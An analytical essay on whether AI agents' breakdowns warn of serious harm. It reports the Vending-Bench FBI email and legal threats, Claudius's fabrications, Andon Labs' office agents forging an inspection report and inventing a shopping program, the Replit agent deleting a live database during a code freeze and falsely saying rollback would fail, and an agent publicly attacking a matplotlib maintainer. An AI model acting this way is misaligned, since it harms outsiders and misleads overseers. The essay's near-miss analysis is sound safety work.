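# Whether AI agents' dramatic breakdowns are harmless or warn of serious harm

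## The episodes and the two ways of reading them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing one action after another until it finishes a task. Agents that run for a long time sometimes lose track of their situation and stop doing the task sensibly. The press often calls this a meltdown; a more neutral word is breakdown. Some breakdowns include an escalation, a step far out of proportion to the agent's problem, such as a threat, a police report or the closing of a business. The two best-known examples come from *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a test in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. One model reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Another gave a supplier one second to pay it $30,926.50.

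Many people find these episodes funny and think no more about them. Others see them as a sample of what agents will do once they have real money, passwords and a way to contact strangers. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who sets up an agent must decide what it may do without asking a person first.

### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that send an email, place an order or look something up. The developer describes the tools to the model in advance. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as more text, and the process repeats. The program doesn't act on text that isn't in this format. In one Vending-Bench run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using the format and wrote that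 it would now advance to the next day. The program found no tool call, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages.

A sandbox is a test environment whose tools should have no effect outside it. Developers can fake the tools, so that an email goes nowhere and another program makes up the reply, or they can give the agent working tools on an isolated computer. According to a note that Willison (2026) published on the products of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, isolation is meant to set a hard boundary on what the agent can reach, so that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it. A fake email tool isn't connected to anything real, but the barrier around an isolated computer may have gaps through which the agent could reach the outside world. Vending-Bench uses fake tools. An external channel is a tool through which the agent can reach people or systems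 outside its operator's control, and real email is the most familiar example.

### How Vending-Bench works

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson run Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI systems for safety. In Latent Space's *Reality*, they said they had been doing unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities for Anthropic and wanted a public one. They chose a vending machine because it was the simplest business they could think of. Each step in running one is easy, so a model that fails at it over months of simulated time is probably failing at something other than the steps. Their second motive was that scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous commonly include an AI system that can make money for itself.

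The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in place. It finds products with a search engine, orders them by email, and tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs, most of which took five to ten hours of real time. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, though it can write notes and look them up. Whenever it writes a message without a tool call, an automatic reply tells it to continue its mission.

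The agent searches the real web for wholesalers and emails the addresses it finds, but no email leaves the simulation. If the address exists, another model, GPT-4o, replies as the wholesaler on the next simulated day, using facts about the firm that the program has looked up. A formula simulates customers' purchases based on price, weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer, with some random noise. An agent's score is its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock.

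Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, finished with $2,217.93 on average. The one human who tried the task, for five hours and with no preparation, made $844.05. But Sonnet's results varied widely. Its net worth grew in three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. All nine models broke down in some runs. Backlund and Petersson give examples of breakdowns that ended in threats or reports to the authorities, but they do not count them, so their paper does not show how often this happened.

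### The FBI run and the supplier run

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier confirms an order by email and gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent treats the goods as delivered and tells the worker to stock them. The goods often come later in the day, so the storeroom is still empty and the worker reports an error. A person would wait a few hours and check again.

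In the shortest Sonnet run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the model did neither. It also mistook ten days without sales for the failure condition, which was actually ten days of unpaid fees. Around message 190, it searched the web for emergency contacts and an "escalation path" to the chief executive of a nonexistent vending-machine support team. Three messages later, it emailed an imaginary executive team about imminent business collapse. At message 245, it gave formal notice that it was closing the business.

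The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account. The model said it had shut everything down, and it called the charge theft. It complained to "all departments" at message 311. At message 359 it addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with the subject line "URGENT: ESCALATION TO FBI CYBER CRIMES DIVISION", reporting the automated seizure of funds from a terminated account. It got an automatic reply with instructions to continue its mission and refused, saying the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It wrote later messages as a federal crime log, which put the stolen sum at $24, and then as a proclamation that the business did not exist under the laws of physics. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

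Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same family, made the opposite mistake and treated delivered goods as missing. It had paid a supplier $272.50, checked the storeroom once before the goods arrived, and never looked again. It wrote to the supplier every day, at first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. The one-second email demanded the $272.50, $154 for 77 days of the machine's fee, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business, a total of $30,926.50. It threatened "TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION" and was signed by a John Johnson. As the fee used up the remaining money, Haiku ordered its simulated worker to prepare a small-claims filing, a press release and a social media campaign. By message 1,781, its claim had reached $54,520.50.

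Other models misread the delivery in the same way but then behaved quite differently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when about half its starting money was still in the account. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure and wrote hundreds of messages lamenting its existence. Then it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived, restocked and made some sales. Many models made this error, escalation was one of several outcomes, and at least one run recovered on its own.

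Why the error snowballs is less clear. One obvious explanation is the length of the history the model has to read. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund recalled that the main lesson of the first test was that very full contexts crashed the models. The paper only partly supports this. When he and Petersson varied the memory of one model, GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse. But on average Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Haiku 24 days before. Across the models, the correlation between the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167, so a full memory is not the trigger, or not the only one. Repetition is another explanation, raised by one of the podcast's hosts. When a model has "closed" its business and then reads about the same $2 charge again and again, its complaint about the charge takes up more and more of what it reads.

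### Claudius

A related episode involving real people happened a few weeks later. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small fridge shop in the company's San Francisco office, selling real snacks to customers who wrote to it on Slack, an office chat program. On 31 March 2025, Claudius cited a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the partner that handled the physical work. When an actual Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. In the morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius wrote many alarmed emails addressed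 to Anthropic's security staff. The date, 1 April, gave it a way out. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, where it learned that someone had altered it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to its baffled customers and went back to selling snacks.

### The harmless reading

The case for shrugging all this off comes to four claims.

1. The acts are too absurd for anyone to act on them.
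2. They happen in sandboxes.
3. They are loud, so people catch them.
4. Better models outgrow them.

Most of the coverage picked up on the absurdity. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that Anthropic's AI "fails hilariously" at business. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, tells the FBI story to the interviewer Anderson Cooper, who laughs about the machine's moral outrage. The reaction is fair, because no investigator was going to open a case over $24 and no supplier would wire $30,000 within a second.

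Yet the absurd parts came late in both runs, so absurdity protects people much less at the start of a breakdown than at the end. Haiku started with 30-day notices of legal action over $272.50 of goods. Such a notice is an ordinary business letter when someone has paid for goods and not received them, but these goods had arrived. A supplier who got one would have to look up the order, answer and perhaps ask a lawyer, and would see a human name at the bottom, with no hint that a program had written it. Claudius's threat to change restocking firms was also something any annoyed shopkeeper might write.

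The two Vending-Bench runs did happen in sandboxes. CBS News reports that the FBI emails never went out, and Petersson told Latent Space that nobody had programmed a way for the FBI to respond. Claudius was only partly sandboxed. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* probably overstates the case when it says the agent repeatedly contacted building security. Anthropic wrote only that Claudius tried to, and its report states that the email tool could not send real emails. The messages that Claudius took for business correspondence went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, his New Yorker account of Anthropic, calls this a precaution taken "for good reason". But the Andon Labs staff and the customers on Slack were real people. Lewis-Kraus describes Claudius writing to Andon's management about the "concerning behavior" of an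 employee there. The accusation did no damage because the employee's boss, Backlund, who received it, knew it came from an AI agent.

The answer "It was only a simulation" also applies to fewer agents every month, though it was a good one in February 2025. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office fridge grew into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. Andon Labs also gave an agent in its own office unrestricted email, unrestricted spending, a phone number and internet access, under close watch.

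A loud breakdown is easy to recognise for someone reading the agent's messages, but its loudness is little evidence that anyone is reading them. An email in capital letters that threatens annihilation is hard to miss, and a person who glanced at either agent's outbox would have stopped the run, but nobody was looking. The Sonnet run went on for about 700 messages after the email to the FBI, and the only reply was the automatic reminder, which CBS News described as "administrators" telling the AI to carry on. Backlund and Petersson could reconstruct the breakdown from the logs afterwards, which is soon enough in a simulation.

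The expectation that better models will stop having these breakdowns seems at first to have the most support. Both runs came from models that are long out of date. One of the Latent Space hosts remarked that later models show the problem less, though he did not call it solved. Backlund agreed and added that models now survive the full simulated year every time. The successor test is meant to be harder, with adversarial suppliers that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page mentions. But newer agents have also caused new problems. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported price-fixing, for example.

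Three of the four claims concern things that would stop an act the agent has already tried to carry out: a sceptical recipient, a sandbox or an attentive reader. Any one of these claims is enough if it holds. The fourth is that, with better models, the agent would not try. The harmless reading can therefore still be right if one or two claims fail, and someone who wants to reject it for a given agent has to show that all four fail for that agent at once.

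### The opposing reading

Those who take the episodes as a warning need only one claim: nothing but the missing tools prevented harm.

The best evidence for this reading is in the logs. The agent called the tool for sending email, with the FBI as the addressee, and from the model's side the act was complete. If the same tool had been connected to a real mail server, the complaint would have arrived without any change in the agent's conduct. CBS News wrote that the agent "drafted" the email and that it was never sent, which is correct about the outcome but can give the impression that the agent held it back. Haiku's last orders are an even clearer example. The simulated worker could stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and count the inventory. The only obstacle to the orders was that it had no tool for filing a lawsuit or issuing a press release.

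Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that the more autonomy people give these systems, the more they have to ask whether the systems are doing what people want. Andon Labs drew a similar conclusion from its real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls escalation a serious risk for agents with more freedom, even though none of the company's agents had followed their violent language with an attempt to gain power.

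The word "nothing" makes the claim too strong, because the simulation withheld help as well as the means of doing damage. Sonnet looked for a support team, which an actual operator of vending machines has. Haiku argued with a supplier whose replies GPT-4o made up. A real supplier could have sent a signed delivery note, or phoned John Johnson and told him to look in his storeroom. An agent with real tools would also be dealing with real people, and some of them would have resolved the matter on the second day.

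It is hard to tell how much human correction would help, because Claudius was the only one of the three agents that had people to correct it. When it was first corrected, and told that there was no Sarah, it threatened to change suppliers. When Backlund told it that it had hallucinated a phone call to his office, it insisted that it had also been there in person. Claudius never carried out its threat and was back to normal within about a day, but it recovered through a false story that happened to fit the date, which is not a reliable way to recover.

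If the agents had had working email accounts, the Sonnet run would have produced a false complaint for a clerk to delete, and the Haiku run would have given a supplier a bad month. Both would have harmed real people, but neither would have come close to a catastrophe. To show that such breakdowns warn of serious harm, one would need two things the logs don't contain: agents with more power than running a vending machine requires, and a reason to think they would behave the same way.

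### Anthropic on both sides

Anthropic's Project Vend report contains both readings, though much of it favors the harmless one. Its tone is amused. Anthropic declines to infer from one example that the future economy will be full of agents with identity crises, and describes Claudius's suspicion of Andon Labs as fleeting and confined to a controlled experiment. It attributes many of the shop's failures to a lack of "scaffolding", meaning better prompts and business tools around the model, and expects the rest to shrink as models get more capable. Although Anthropic declined to hire Claudius, it concludes that AI middle managers are plausibly on the horizon, which suggests that it thinks the problems are temporary.

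The same report argues that wider use of AI-run businesses would make similar mishaps more serious. Behaviour like Claudius's could distress customers and co-workers. Its quick turn against a business partner resembles what Anthropic's alignment researchers had found elsewhere, that models could be righteous and over-eager enough to put legitimate businesses at risk. And if many agents run on similar models, they may go wrong for similar reasons at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* highlighted this part of the report when it presented the episode as a warning.

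Claudius did little harm running a fridge in an office full of AI researchers, but similar agents could do more elsewhere, with other tools and among people who do not know what they are dealing with. These two claims are compatible, and Anthropic seems to believe both. Its report gives less reason to hope that the behaviour will go away. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant left it too ready to say yes, and it offers remedies for the bad pricing and the discounts that resulted. But it writes that it does not understand what led Claudius to take itself for a man in a blazer for two days, or quite how Claudius recovered.

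## How to tell whether a harmless episode is a near miss

Harmless episodes can differ greatly in how close they came to causing harm. Safety engineers call an event a near miss if it did no harm but could have if one more safeguard had been missing. For an AI agent, the safeguard that prevented harm may be a sandbox, a human reviewer, a spam filter or the agent's own restraint. Whether a breakdown was a near miss therefore depends on what the agent did and what stopped it. Most retellings quote the agent's all-caps text but leave out both of these details.

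### Five things to write down

Five facts about an episode are enough for a first judgement:

- the trigger, meaning the event the agent was reacting to
- the words the agent wrote, including any reasoning its operators can read
- the tool calls that the surrounding program carried out
- the recipient of each call, which may be a stranger, the operator or only the agent's own notes
- the barrier that kept the episode from doing harm

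Words and tool calls need separate entries because a model can write anything it likes without changing anything outside the conversation.

The $2 fee triggered the FBI email, which reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The agent also copied in a legal department, a finance department and an executive team that did not exist. The program accepted the call to the email tool just as it accepted orders to suppliers, and as far as the agent could tell, the complaint had gone out. No reviewer read it first, so only the sandbox stopped it from being delivered.

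The same list makes much of what followed less dramatic. In the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson published, the federal crime log and the proclamation about the laws of physics are plain text, written in reply to the automatic reminder. They involved no tool call and had no recipient, so, unlike the email, they would have been just as harmless if the agent had had a real mailbox.

Haiku's threats to its supplier needed one too. Haiku complained that the supplier's answer was evasive, so it had received a reply. Only wholesalers with real addresses get simulated replies, so the threats were probably addressed to a real firm.

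### Seven machines in real offices

The best material for testing this method comes from agents that dealt with real customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents that ran them used six models, served more than 500 people and made more than $14,000 in sales. They chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers messaged them on Slack. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly.

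In one office, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as chief executive. Andon's staff paid refunds by hand, and at one point they did not answer for a while when customers were asking for refunds. The chief executive, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent, said the silence had lasted 30 minutes or more. It then filled its reasoning with capital letters, skulls and explosions, declaring an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and claiming that the payment system had been annihilated and the customers' operations destroyed. Andon Labs call this the nuclear payment crisis and say it produced many similar passages.

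The language is at least as violent as Haiku's, but the agent only created many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon describes as practically meaningless. Its main failure was that it stopped doing useful work. Nobody outside the system received the notes or tasks, and no barrier had to stop the agent, because it attempted nothing that could have hurt anyone.

Two calmer episodes came closer to having effects in the outside world. In one, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote a courteous email to a partnership office at MIT, claiming to be developing an "algorithm sourcing service" and asking for a meeting about licences. A human reviewer rejected the email, so it was never sent. In the other, people noticed that the agent could see only the display names of Slack users. They made a profile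 identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final step of every purchase.

| Episode | Trigger | Words | Tool calls | Recipient | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI email | $2 fee after a supposed closure | Accusation of cybercrime | Email sent inside the simulation | FBI complaint centre | Sandbox |
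| Haiku's threats | Delivered goods taken for missing | Threat of legal destruction | Emails sent inside the simulation | Supplier, probably with a real address | Sandbox |
| Nuclear payment crisis | Staff slow to pay refunds | Apocalypse, annihilation | Notes and tasks | None outside the system | None needed |
| MIT email | Customer with a pretend budget | Polite business letter | Email submitted, not sent | University office | Human reviewer |
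| $5 MacBooks | Customer posing as staff | Agreement to sell | No purchase completed | Customers and a seller | Human approval |

Alarming language is a poor guide to how close an episode came to causing harm. The clearest example is an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Petersson asked it for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it should be honest, then decided that a made-up link was fine. It replied in ordinary office prose that an inspection on 31 July 2025 had found no fire hazards, gave a link to the full report and claimed to have emailed a copy. The reply reached its recipient, and it did no harm only because Petersson knew there had been no inspection.

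Alarm can even be useful if it reaches people who can respond. Another agent held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent sent Andon an "URGENT FINANCIAL ALERT" that listed costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40, and asked whether it should revise the orders. It eventually cancelled them. The tone resembles that of Sonnet's early emails about business collapse, but this message went to real people who could answer. Andon also found that reminding an agent about its profit goal and the feasibility of its plan helped keep it on track. This is some evidence that human contact would have shortened the Vending-Bench breakdowns, though an agent that is too generous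 may be easier to correct than one that thinks someone is robbing it.

Questioning an agent is a less dependable check. When Backlund asked a GPT-5 agent how it placed orders on Amazon, it described a nonexistent program that filled the shopping cart for a person to approve. He asked for details, and it gave a name and a list of inputs. When he threatened to shut the agent down, it offered to stop using the program. Andon say that practically all the deception they found was like this, invented to please whoever was asking.

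They found no attempt to seize power. The agents tried to enter new markets and win customers, as any business would. None tried to collect sensitive information from customers, and none refused maintenance or a shutdown. In the office with three agents, the two subordinates worked under the chief executive for months without overruling it. The only worrying sign was the chief executive's talk of empires and nuclear authority, and no power-seeking action followed it.

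Andon still warns about escalation, because models' language becomes grander as they read their own output and each other's. The escalation was usually worst when agents talked to each other. In extreme cases, the sense of urgency became so strong that the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon worries about what a misunderstanding could lead to in that state, whether or not the agents want power.

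The absence of power grabs is reassuring only to the extent that Andon could have detected one. Staff read almost every exchange with customers. Other language models checked the rest of the agents' output in short, overlapping segments, and a reasoning model later reviewed longer stretches of the history. Andon admits that the real-time monitors often lack the context to tell whether an agent is telling the truth. An attempt to seize an account or refuse a shutdown would probably have stood out anyway, and human approval of purchases would have blocked the result without hiding the attempt. The absence of power grabs is therefore decent evidence of restraint, at least for these models in friendly offices where people tried to trick them several times a day.

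### How nuclear engineers rate a near miss

A near miss deserves much more attention if it shares its cause with a serious accident, because it then helps us estimate how likely that accident is. Engineers call such a near miss a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) limits the term to events in the chain that leads to an accident, though some people also count changes in an organisation's culture.

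The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest experience of separating accident precursors from insignificant events. In 1978, a review group advised it to analyse what accidents operating mishaps might have become. A reactor core at Three Mile Island was badly damaged in March 1979, and the NRC set up its precursor programme that summer. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the programme's history and method.

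The method uses a diagram called an event tree. The tree starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of outside electricity, and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Analysts estimate the probability of each branch from operating experience. After a real mishap, they mark the systems that failed and add up the probabilities of the remaining paths that end in a damaged core, allowing for the chance that the operators would have fixed the problem in time. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was broken but was never needed, the analysts instead calculate how much the defect raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

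The NRC counts broken equipment as a precursor when the result is at least one in a million, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. It calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 or more, and significant at one in 1,000 or more. For an event such as a reactor shutdown, the lowest threshold can be higher, depending on the plant.

The worst entry in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) is a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, started by an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, but workers kept the core cool with other pumps. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at four in ten. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* adds that the workers had little time to spare, and that a single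 mistake or miscommunication could have undone their improvised repairs.

The same list includes a relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, rated at one in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse failure is the textbook example of a precursor, but the NRC rated it only after the Three Mile Island accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, mocks how easily everyone recognizes precursors in hindsight.

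Few reported mishaps turn out to be precursors. The programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screeners dropped 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the rest, plus one more that had no report. Even among precursors, a few carry most of the risk. Two of the 74 from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so a count of precursors would be a poor measure of danger.

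How dramatic an event was does not affect the calculation. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. The analysts put the risk at six in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so they did not count it. In October one of Waterford's emergency diesel generators failed a routine test, and the analysts judged that it could not have been relied on for 94 days. They did count that event, on a preliminary rating. Because the thresholds for the two events differ, the fire was not necessarily the smaller risk.

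The NRC also counts failures in tests, which supports calling the FBI email a near miss even though nobody could have come to harm in that run. At the Duane Arnold plant in 1977, six steam relief valves failed a bench test. Four did not open, and two opened only at too high a pressure. Nobody was in danger during the test, but the event has a rating of two in 1,000 because the plant relied on those valves. A failure in a sandbox is informative for the same reason if someone uses the same agent for real work. The comparison is weaker for a language model than for a valve, since a change of prompt, tools or company can change how the model behaves.

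Agents also lack much of what makes the nuclear ratings possible. Sattison points out that US plants must report failures by law, that resident inspectors would notice any they left out, and that analysts have mature models of how accidents unfold. He also wants a programme sensitive enough to catch precursors without too many "false detects". Andon Labs and the Vending-Bench team, by contrast, chose which episodes to publish, and nobody has branch probabilities for a vending agent. The idea is still worth pursuing, because the NRC's first models were good enough to rank events across the industry even though they were crude, with four starting events and one standard set of trees for each of two reactor types.

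### Why counting mishaps is not enough

An older, simpler idea would need no modelling. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in the 1930s that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that small accidents have the same causes as large ones, so reducing the small ones will prevent the large ones. If the ratio held for AI agents, about one in 330 mishaps would be a disaster, and every comic breakdown would count as one of those mishaps.

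There are good reasons not to use it that way. Heinrich's original data are lost, so no one can check the ratio, and it is unclear where he drew the line between minor and major accidents. He was also writing about similar accidents, and a slip on a refinery's stairs is not similar to an explosion. James Howe, a former safety official of the United Auto Workers union, complains in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that because of the ratio, managers wrongly expect major accidents to disappear once they deal with the minor ones. He says some companies that won awards for low injury rates later had some of the worst catastrophes of the preceding decade.

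One direct test compared 20 fatal accidents at work with 79 serious but non-fatal ones, after investigators had examined each site. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* reports that the two groups differed both in the type of accident and in the factors behind it. This favours the rival view, which the paper attributes to Petersen, that minor and major injuries arise from different circumstances. The test is small and covers only serious accidents, so it does not directly concern near misses. But if fatal accidents have different causes from other serious accidents, it is hard to assume that close calls and deaths have the same causes.

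For agents, then, someone has to argue for a shared cause case by case. The FBI email plausibly shares a cause with more serious harm. The agent misread its situation, concluded that someone was committing a crime against it, and used the strongest channel it had. An agent in charge of a company's bank account could make the same mistake and freeze payments or accuse an employee. The Cybertruck sale came from eagerness to please customers, which could cost an operator a lot of money but is unlikely to make an agent report someone to the police. Nobody has shown that the language in the nuclear payment crisis shares a cause with harmful acts, and in Andon's experience so far, the language has occurred without them.

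According to Safety+Health, Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on people's failings, and the critic Fred Manuele thinks this figure did the most harm because it directs prevention at the worker. His objection applies to agents too. Andon list the $5 MacBooks as a fault in their own software, which gave the agent no way to tell apart two users with the same name, though it would have been just as easy to blame the model.

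### From breakdown to harm

The nuclear method can be carried over to agents in a simple form. For an escalation to do harm in a given run, five things have to happen:

- B: the agent breaks down.
- E: it tries to escalate through an action, not only in words.
- T: it has a tool that can carry out the action.
- N: no barrier stops the action in time.
- H: the completed action does harm.

The probability of harm is the product

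P(harm) = P(B) × P(E | B) × P(T | B, E) × P(N | B, E, T) × P(H | B, E, T, N)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula leaves out harm from agents that have not broken down, such as the one that forged the inspection report. If any factor is zero, so is the product, and each of the harmless reading's four claims concerns a different part of it. The hope that better models will outgrow the problem concerns P(B) and P(E | B). Sandboxes bring the third factor down, attentive readers the fourth, and sceptical recipients the fifth.

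To rate an episode as the NRC would, an evaluator sets the probability of every step that has already happened to 1 and considers the steps that remain. In the FBI run, the agent broke down and tried to escalate. If the same agent had a working mailbox and no reviewer, the third and fourth factors would also be 1. The remaining factor would be the chance that a false complaint does harm. It would be likely to waste a few minutes of a clerk's time but very unlikely to cause anything grave. In the nuclear payment crisis, only the breakdown had happened, and it is unclear whether an agent in that state would ever act on its language. By this measure, the FBI email was closer to harm, even though it sounded less dramatic.

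It would be a mistake to multiply separate estimates of the factors as if they were independent. The NRC takes special care over what it calls windowed events, in which two safeguards are out of action at the same time. In one of its examples, a test revealed that a generator could not have worked for a month, and a second one was down for maintenance for five days of that month. Agents can have the same problem. The nuclear payment crisis began because Andon's staff, who were also a barrier, were not answering. If an agent's emails need approval, nothing goes out while the staff are absent. But if someone only reads the outbox now and then, the absence that sets off the agent's breakdown also removes the person who would have caught the problem.

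### How little five runs settle

A simulation can measure only the first two factors, and the original Vending-Bench measures them very roughly. Backlund and Petersson ran Sonnet five times, and one run is known to have ended in a report to the FBI. If the other four did not, which the paper doesn't state, the observed rate is 20%, but with only five runs the real rate could be very different.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating which true rates are compatible with the result. If the true rate per run were p, the probability of at least one report to the police in five runs would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.5%. The probability of no more than one report would be (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 72%. So one report in five runs fits any true rate from about 0.5% to 72%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An operator with a single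 machine might never see a report if the true rate were at the low end of that range, but most runs would produce one if it were at the high end.

A few runs without an escalation are weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model has none in five runs, its true escalation rate could still be as high as about 45%, the value of p at which (1 − p)⁵ equals 5%. (Using 2.5% instead, as in the calculation for one report, gives 52%.) A newer model with no escalations in five runs may therefore be much better than Sonnet 3.5 or no better at all. Similarly, if each of Andon's seven real machines counts as one trial, the absence of power grabs is compatible with a rate of up to about 35% per machine. This is probably too pessimistic because the machines ran for months, but a better estimate would depend on how many crises like the nuclear one the agents went through, and Andon do not give that number.

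More runs would improve the estimate, but only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a model would have to complete 299 runs without escalating. At about 25 million tokens a run, that is roughly 7.5 billion tokens for one model with one set of instructions. A large laboratory could probably pay for this, but the runs would still measure the rate only in a simulated vending business, where no real person answers the agent's emails.

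## Whether agents with real tools have escalated in the same way

We can't calculate the missing escalation rates from incidents outside simulations, because nobody knows how many agents are in use or how often they go wrong undetected. But a single well-documented case of an agent escalating through a working tool would refute the strict claim that agents never escalate outside sandboxes.

For an incident to match the FBI email, an agent would have to lose track of its situation after a small setback, respond with an act far out of proportion to it, and affect people or systems outside a test. Claudius, the office shopkeeper, came close in 2025, but its email tool could not send real emails. Other agents have since had working tools.

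### The deleted database at Replit

The company Replit makes a coding agent that builds and runs software from users' descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from its database queries and "panicked".

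Told this way, the story sounds like the FBI run with real data, because the agent misreads something odd but harmless and does something drastic. Lemkin got his records back with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, although the agent had told him this would not work.

The freeze was an instruction to hold back, but the agent's software permissions still allowed it to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a change to those permissions: the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

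The deletion is well documented, since Lemkin posted screenshots and Masad confirmed it, but the only evidence for the panic is the agent's own account. A language model answers a question about its past conduct like any other question, by producing text that fits its context. That context includes the record of its tool calls, so it can often describe correctly what it did, but it has no record of the computation that led to the choice. When an angry user demands to know why his data is gone, a confession in human terms fits that context well. Programmers have written many stories about deleting something in a panic, and a model trained on such stories could write one whether or not anything like panic came before the command.

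Lemkin was able to check another of the agent's statements, about the rollback, and it was false. The GPT-5 agent's account of how it shopped on Amazon was also false. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a post on why AI assistants seem so human, cites Claudius's promise to wear a blazer while delivering snacks as an example of a model describing itself as a person.

In the same post, Anthropic also gives a reason not to dismiss the word "panicked" altogether. It writes that assistants express distress when they get stuck, and that recent interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, suggests that AIs think about their own behaviour in human-like terms. Something resembling panic may therefore have contributed to the deletion, but the agent's apology can't establish that. A better test would be to restart the agent many times from just before the deletion,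 sometimes with the empty query results and sometimes with normal ones. If it deleted the database much more often after empty results, those results would be the trigger, regardless of how the agent described its state.

The agent may instead have made a serious but ordinary mistake, without any breakdown. Coding agents often rebuild a database to match new code, which does no damage on a development copy. The agent may have mistaken the live database for such a copy, or not considered the difference. The published evidence fits this explanation about as well as it fits panic.

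### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent became hostile to a stranger, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Using the account crabby-rathbun, the agent had proposed a change to the library's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Willison (2026) reports that the change answered a request for a minor speed improvement labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the request was open only to human contributors, and the volunteers were already struggling with a flood of AI-generated code.

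The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it under the closed proposal. Closing the proposal was a routine chore for Shambaugh and about as small a setback for the agent as a $2 fee. The agent was able to accuse him publicly by name because it didn't need anyone's approval to publish.

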